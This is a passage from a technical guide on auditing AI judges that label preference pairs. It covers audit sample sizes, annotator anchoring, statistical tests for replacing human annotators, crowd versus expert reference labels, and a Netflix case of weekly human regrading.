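| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted spread of 1–5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

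With the better method for each dataset, AUROC rose by about 0.16 on both. An AUROC of 0.65 is still a weak signal, so a router using it would send people many pairs on which annotators agree and miss many on which they disagree. Training the model also required several votes per pair. MultiPref contains roughly 40,000 judgements, which would cost about $40,000 at a dollar each.

AI judges can estimate the human split more cheaply, but a panel of them adds little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* compared the votes of 32 models with those of 100 people on three ChaosNLI tasks. The panel estimated the human split only as well as 2.3 to 3.75 human votes per item would. Even with an unlimited number of similar judges, the extrapolated figure was at most 4.0, because the judges make many of the same errors.

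Asking one judge to predict the split may work at least as well. In Lail's test, each prediction was worth about five human labels. The two figures were calculated differently, so the comparison is loose. Lail also found that the predictions were about three times as far from the true split as a sample of 50 people would be. Even so, a prediction that costs a cent is a better starting point than a hard label, which records no split.

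A developer can also report contested pairs without choosing a winner. Nakamura and colleagues propose computing bounds on the win rate by counting every ambiguous item first as a loss and then as a win. If 2,000 of 10,000 test pairs are contested and a new model wins 4,400 of the other 8,000, its win rate lies between 44% and 64%. If 39% of the pairs were contested, the bounds would be 39 points apart and would seldom show which model is better.

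### A floor for every category

Another remedy is to audit a fixed minimum number of pairs in every category. This works better than a flat percentage, which gives too few labels in small categories, since 2% of a category with 300 pairs is six labels.

Suppose the developer draws 30 pairs from each of ten categories and buys two human labels for each pair, for $600. In a category where people split 60–40, two people disagree on 48% of pairs, or about 14 of the 30. In a category where they disagree only because each annotator errs 10% of the time, the figure is 18%, or about five. Thirty pairs per category are enough to flag most contested categories, but not to rank them.

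The same labels show whether the judge leans to one side. If people choose the complying answer 60% of the time and the judge chooses it 90% of the time, 30 pairs will usually reveal the difference, but they won't reveal a 10-point difference. The $600 is nearly a third of the money for human labels in the small project, though this fixed cost hardly matters in a large one.

### Topics that always go to people

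A developer can also name topics, such as refusals, politics or medicine, that always go to people. This protects against a confident, one-sided judge, but it would probably have missed the preference for long or formatted answers, which causes far more disagreement than refusals do in both datasets.

Labeling pairs where the disagreement involves refusing or complying can also be expensive. If the two categories of paired refusals don't overlap, such pairs made up about a quarter of MultiPref's diverging pairs, which is about a tenth of the whole dataset. A project with the same mix would spend at least half of its $2,000 on one label for each of them. Most projects would have fewer such pairs, because MultiPref includes prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

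Collecting one label per pair may not be the best use of people on topics where they disagree. Zhang and colleagues note that developers who care about diverse views often set a consistent policy, such as refusing whenever any user would expect a refusal. A group of people can discuss 50 examples and write a rule for the judge to apply to thousands of pairs, which affects far more labels than voting on individual pairs. However, the rule reflects the views of the people who wrote it, so someone outside the group should label a sample of the pairs the judge has labeled.

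### The case for AI labels on matters of taste

Many contested pairs concern length, format or style, and there are good reasons to leave most of these to an AI judge. If 60% of people prefer the shorter answer, a judge that always picks it will agree with the next person 60% of the time, while a randomly chosen person will do so only 52%. The money saved can buy labels on hard pairs. Nakamura and colleagues, whose human coders were attentive and used the same rules as the models, see little reason to prefer human coding for quality alone.

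This case depends on the judge's preferences resembling people's, which developers can't assume. Most of the judges in *Judging the Judges* favoured formatting far more than people did. The judge also has to estimate the share of people who prefer each response instead of picking a winner. Otherwise the minority's preference is lost, however well the judge predicts the majority's.

The developer can check both conditions cheaply with the 60 labels collected in each category under a floor. Suppose people choose the longer answer 55% of the time, but the judge predicts an average share of 75%. The developer can lower the judge's shares until they average 55%, then train on the adjusted shares for the whole category. This corrects the category average but doesn't improve the prediction for any single pair.

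The case for AI labels is weaker when a pair involves refusals or advice about other people's lives. A reader who dislikes bullet points can ask for prose, but a user who gets a refusal may have no other way to get an answer, and one who gets dangerous instructions can't undo the harm. If a developer can't afford human votes on all of these pairs, the next best option is to leave the unlabelled ones out of training until someone has written a policy for them.

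## Auditing the router while it runs

A router that meets its error target in the first week may miss it in the fourth, because the prompts, the answers and sometimes the judge change while the project runs. Annotators don't normally see the pairs that the judge labels with high confidence, so errors in those labels go unnoticed unless someone audits a sample of them.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

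A workable procedure has five steps:

1. When a pair arrives, a program puts it in the audit with a fixed probability, such as 4%, before anyone sees the judge's label or the router's decision.
2. The judge labels the pair and the router assigns it as usual. The program stores both results.
3. Two people label the pair without seeing the AI label, and a third does so if they disagree. The majority gives the reference label.
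4. The developer computes the judge's error for each category of prompt, separately for the pairs the router accepted and those it sent to people.
5. The developer resets the cut-off if the error on accepted pairs is above target, or if the judge, the prompts or the guidelines have changed.

The third label can change the verdict only when the first two differ, so buying it only then gives the same result as always buying three. If each person mislabels 10% of pairs, the first two differ on 18% of them, and a pair needs 2.18 labels on average.

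The audited pairs must stay out of the judge's prompt. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a guide to combining human and AI ratings, likewise recommends choosing the items for human labelling at random and tuning the judge on other data.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that AI judges often repeat each other's errors, so a second AI judge cannot replace the human annotators. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger of a circular evaluation loop, in which unverified judges assess model outputs and nobody notices their mistakes.

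### How many pairs to audit

The number of pairs depends on the error rate p and on the margin of error the developer will accept. For 95% confidence:

pairs needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

For an error rate of 10% and a margin of 3 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0009, or 385 pairs. A margin of 6 points needs 97 pairs, and 30 pairs give a margin of about 11 points. If the error rate is 20%, a 3-point margin needs 683 pairs.

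The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so 385 pairs are enough for a dataset of 10,000 pairs or a million. But each category needs its own sample, because 385 pairs spread over ten categories leave about 38 in each. Very small categories need fewer pairs, and one with only 300 needs 169 for a 3-point margin.

In the $2,100 project, auditing 385 pairs at about 2.2 labels each would cost $840, or 42% of the money for human labels. A sample of 97 pairs would cost about $210 and is more realistic. A project 100 times as large could audit 385 pairs in each of ten categories for about $8,400, or 4% of its budget.

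Those figures cover all pairs, however they were routed. If the router accepts 80% of the judge's labels, the developer has to draw 482 pairs to get 385 with accepted labels.

As with a calibration set, buying only one human label per audited pair measures disagreement instead of judge error. A developer who knows the human error h can correct for this:

judge error = (disagreement − h) ÷ (1 − 2h)

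If the judge and the annotator disagree on 18% of pairs and h is 10%, the judge's error rate is (0.18 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 10%. Dividing by 0.80 magnifies the sampling error, so 385 pairs give a margin of 4.8 points instead of 3. The correction fails if the judge and the annotator make the same mistakes, as they might with the neatly commented faulty programs.

### Reading the results by route

Judge error on accepted pairs shows whether the router is letting through bad labels. To compute the human advantage, the developer also needs the error of a single person outside the panel. Pairs that the router sent to people already have a label from such a person, but accepted pairs need one more label. The table shows a made-up audit.

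| Category | Route | Judge error | One person's error | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | Accepted | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| Programs | Accepted | 24% | 9% | 15 points |
| Programs | Sent to people | 26% | 10% | 16 points |
| Family advice | Sent to people | 45% | 40% | 5 points |

People label programs better than the judge does on both routes, so the router's confidence signal is not separating the programs it should send to people from those it should leave to the judge.

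On contested pairs, such as those about family advice, the audit should record how people split as well as the majority preference. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study the difficulty that arises when rating criteria allow several valid readings but the developer checks the judge against one gold label per item.

### Hiding the AI's answer

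People who see an AI label before choosing tend to move towards it, an effect called anchoring. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), annotators assigning topics to transcripts agreed with a language model 43.9% of the time when working alone and 71.5% of the time when they saw its suggestions. The model's measured accuracy was also much higher against the assisted labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five annotators labelled each quotation, and all five agreed on 8% of the quotations without help and on 38% when GPT-4's labels were already highlighted.

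Annotators who see the judge's choice during an audit are drawn toward it, which makes the judge look better than it is. In *The LLM Effect*, disagreement fell from 56.1% to 28.5% when annotators saw suggestions. If the true disagreement in an audit were 18%, the same proportional drop would bring the measured rate down to about 9%, and the developer would conclude that the judge met a 10% target. Anchoring may be weaker when annotators choose between two answers than when they pick from many topics, but that isn't a safe assumption for an audit.

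There is some contrary evidence. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked an AI's labels for emotions in 40 short texts, then labelled without seeing the AI's labels. Agreement fell only slightly, but labelling took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. Two people and 40 texts are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If pay is proportional to time, though, hiding the labels raises the price of a $1 audit label to $1.50.

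Audit pairs should also look like ordinary work. If annotators normally see the AI's label and it disappears only on audited pairs, they can tell which pairs are being audited and may take more care with them. The simplest solution is to hide the AI's label on every pair that humans label.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

An error rate of 10% or 20% does not show whether a person would have done better. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for deciding whether an AI judge may replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. For preference pairs, it works like this:

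1. Leave out one annotator, and score that person on each pair by the share of the other annotators who agree with the label. Score the judge in the same way.
2. Count the share of pairs on which the judge's score is at least as high as the person's, and the share on which the person's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count towards both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε.
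4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The hypothesis that the test tries to reject is that the judge is worse by at least the allowance:

judge's share ≤ person's share − ε

The allowance reflects the lower cost of AI labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

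Suppose that, on 100 pairs, the judge scores higher than the left-out annotator on 12, the annotator scores higher on 18, and they tie on 70. The judge then does at least as well as the annotator on 0.82 of the pairs, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 0.88, a gap of 0.06. With ε = 0.2, the p-value is about 0.006 and the judge wins. With ε = 0.1, the p-value is about 0.23 and the judge does not win. Because ε depends on the type of annotator, the same labels can give opposite results depending on how the annotators are classified.

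Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. The table shows how many passed when the prompt contained no examples. Two datasets needed models that can read images, so they tested only four models on those.

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Emotional support in AI answers | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
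| MT-Bench | Comparison of two conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts | Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Star ratings of reviews | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 2 of 4 |
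| KiloGram | Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

With four worked examples in the prompt, two models also passed on SummEval, so at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. No model passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset of preference pairs. That result is weak evidence about current judges, because the models date from 2024 and MT-Bench's three experts compared only 120 pairs of conversations.

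Results also differed within datasets. On the skin images, all the models passed the test for colour features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. On the summaries, most passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. A developer should therefore run the test separately for each category that matters.

A pass still doesn't mean that human labels are a poor purchase. With two possible labels and three annotators who err independently at the same rate h, the expected gap between the two shares is:

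gap = human advantage × (1 − 2h)

On the hard pairs in the $2,100 project, the human advantage is 15 points and h is 10%, so the gap is 12 points. That is within the allowance for experts, and with 300 pairs the judge would usually pass. Yet the allocation rule sends all the human labels to these pairs.

The test is weaker still on contested pairs. If people split 60–40, humans have a 10-point advantage over a judge that tosses a coin, and h is 40%, so the gap is only 2 points. With 100 pairs and the experts' allowance, that judge would pass easily.

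### Audits with changing annotators

If 100 workers audit 385 pairs with three labels per pair, each worker labels about 12 pairs, too few for a separate test against each person. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to this situation. The group includes all three researchers who proposed the original test.

Their method draws a random sample of the items with replacement, picks three human labels for each, and computes how well the labels agree, using Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). It then swaps one human label per item for the judge's label and recomputes the agreement. After many repetitions, the judge passes if agreement with the judge in the panel is reliably no worse than agreement among people alone, minus a margin:

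margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If people agree at 0.50, the margin is 0.05, so the mixed panel's agreement may fall as low as 0.45. Omar and colleagues shrink the margin for larger panels, because one swapped label matters less in a panel of ten than in a panel of three.

One study tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With prompts that asked for reasoning first, the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. When each model used the best of five prompting methods, 95 passed, or 47%, though part of that rise may come from having five chances. Judges that passed with 300 items often passed with about 100 too. At a dollar a label, such a test costs $300.

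Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that people share too little signal for the judge to preserve. A 60–40 split gives agreement of about 0.04, so the rule excludes the pairs on which random guessing could pass. They also caution that a judge can pass without matching a smaller group of annotators, and suggest testing each group separately.

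The guide to combining human and AI ratings sets a cruder minimum, treating a judge as not worth using if its Cohen's kappa with people is below about 0.43. That corresponds to agreement on about 72% of pairs when both answers win equally often.

### Which people set the standard

All of these measures depend on who supplies the reference labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, compared crowd workers with screened experts on MultiPref, the dataset from *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024). Two annotators from each group had labelled each of its 10,461 pairs.

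Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowd workers and experts chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, and their labels differed on 23.6% when ties are included. Jha calls 9.2% a floor because pairs with unanimous groups are probably easier. On the full dataset, the rate of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how a split group is counted.

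Random mistakes could produce much of this. If both groups had identical preferences, ties never occurred and each person erred independently on 18% of pairs, two unanimous groups would pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. Comparing two groups of the same kind would show how much of the difference comes from expertise, but the preprint doesn't do this.

The judges agreed consistently but only slightly more with the crowd than with the experts. Jha ran two Qwen models and one Gemma model on 2,500 pairs each, in both answer orders. On pairs where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, it agreed with the crowd majority more than with the expert majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points. On all the pairs, with the two orders combined, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three confidence intervals touched zero.

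Even so, a lean of 5 points is larger than the 3-point margin of an audit with 385 pairs. A project that switches its auditors from crowd workers to experts could measure a 5-point rise in judge error even if the judge hasn't changed. Jha conjectures that the difference between groups also affects routing and reward-model training, but did not test either. If so, a developer who calibrates on crowd labels would measure a lower judge error, and set a looser cut-off, than one who calibrates on expert labels.

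Answer order mattered more than expertise. Swapping the answers reversed 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of the three judges' verdicts. If the judge sees each pair in only one order, an audit of its labels will therefore mix position errors with other errors.

Rankings can hide all of this, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that the underlying labels are right. The six models in MultiPref ranked in the same order under expert and crowd labels, even though individual labels differed. The choice of group still moved each model's win rate by about 2 points, and Jha estimates that this would reorder at least two models on a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time.

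### Weekly regrading at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan et al., 2026) describes an ongoing audit at Netflix. A language model writes short explanations of why a film or series might suit a viewer, and AI judges pass or reject them against written criteria. The system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week during a five-week test on the Netflix mobile app.

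Each week, at least three people regraded each of about 300 explanations. The sample included explanations from every outcome, whether they were shown unchanged, shown after a rewrite, or dropped because they kept failing. Sampling the dropped ones is equivalent to auditing both routes, and it catches a judge that is too strict. The sample also favoured new titles, where errors were most likely to appear first.

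A sample like this must be weighted to give an overall error rate. Suppose a developer audits 200 accepted pairs and 100 pairs sent to people, and the judge errs on 8% of the first group and 30% of the second. The plain average is 15.3%. If the router accepts 80% of all pairs, the weighted rate is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 30%, or 12.4%.

Netflix does not use a fixed error target. It scores the judge and every rater against the majority label, then raises an alert if:

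judge's score < average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

The judge must score no more than two standard deviations below the raters' mean. If three raters score 90%, 89% and 88%, the judge needs at least 87%. If they score 90%, 84% and 72%, it needs only about 64%. Kong and colleagues chose this rule so that a week of hard items would not count against the judge. With three raters, though, the standard deviation is very uncertain, and the threshold is lowest where people disagree most. On preference data, the rule would rarely flag a one-sided judge on contested pairs.

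An alert is meant to start an automatic revision of the judge's criteria. A person must approve the new version, and the old one stays available in case the new one fails. No alert occurred during the test, so the automatic revision has not run on live traffic. The judge may have performed well throughout, or the alert rule may be too lenient to detect a moderate decline.

In the weekly reading, raters still found recurring faults that the scores missed, such as comparisons of stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultures, and explanations that met every criterion but read oddly. Experts then rewrote the guidelines for both the raters and the judge. Kong and colleagues do not say whether raters could see the judge's verdict, so anchoring may have raised the measured agreement.

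Netflix also described the system on its technology blog on 14 October 2026. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a summary on a Japanese technology site, the post's main conclusion is that an AI judge should never run alone.

### When to recalibrate

What a developer has to buy after a change depends on what changed.

| Change | Existing human labels | What to do |
|---|---|---|
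| Judge model, its prompt or its output format | Still valid | Run the new judge on the labelled pairs |
| Source of prompts, or the model writing the answers | Valid for the old pairs only | Label a random sample of new pairs |
| Guidelines for annotators | Out of date | Relabel old pairs under the new guidelines |
| Annotators | Reflect the old group | Have both groups label some of the same pairs |

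A change of judge is therefore the cheapest case to audit. Running the new judge on 500 labelled pairs costs about $5, and the test is fair as long as nobody tuned the judge on those pairs. Developers have no good reason to skip it, because a new judge can change the scores even when the answers stay the same (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*).

Small changes to a judge's setup can also change its verdicts. Jha kept one judge's prompt, temperature and random seed fixed but asked for the verdict as a bare digit instead of in a structured format. The judge agreed with its earlier verdicts on only 47.2% of 500 pairs, with 146 verdicts moving from A to B and three from B to A.

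Auditing costs more after the model that writes the answers is updated, because old labels provide little information about the judge's error on new answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one calibration to compare two models can introduce severe bias. In some cases the estimate favored the wrong model with high apparent confidence.

### Warning signs

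Some signs of trouble appear between full audits.

| Sign | Possible cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The human share falls in one category | The judge has become more confident, rightly or wrongly | Audit more accepted pairs in that category |
| People agree with the judge more after they start seeing its labels | Anchoring | Hide the labels on a random half of the pairs and compare |
| Error on accepted pairs is above target | New prompts, new answers or a changed judge | Label more pairs, then tighten the cut-off |

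The router's records already contain the share of pairs sent to humans, so tracking it requires no extra data. If 500 pairs a week concern medicines and the human share of them falls from 20% to 12%, the drop is probably not due to chance. The judge may have improved, or a new version may report higher confidence without being more accurate. Only human labels on the pairs that the router has started leaving to the judge can show which happened.

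The error rate is much noisier. Spreading 385 audited pairs over six weeks gives about 64 a week, which would contain 6 or 7 errors on average if the true rate is 10%. If the developer sets an alarm at 12 errors, it goes off falsely in about 2% of weeks. The alarm catches a jump to 20% in about 65% of weeks but a rise to 13% in only 12%, so a slow decline in accuracy can go undetected for the whole project.

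With ten categories and 64 pairs in each, at least one false alarm would occur in about one week in five. After a first alarm, it makes sense to label another batch from that category. If the second batch confirms the problem, the developer should tighten the cut-off and recheck the labels accepted since the last good audit, because a stricter router doesn't correct wrong labels already in the dataset.
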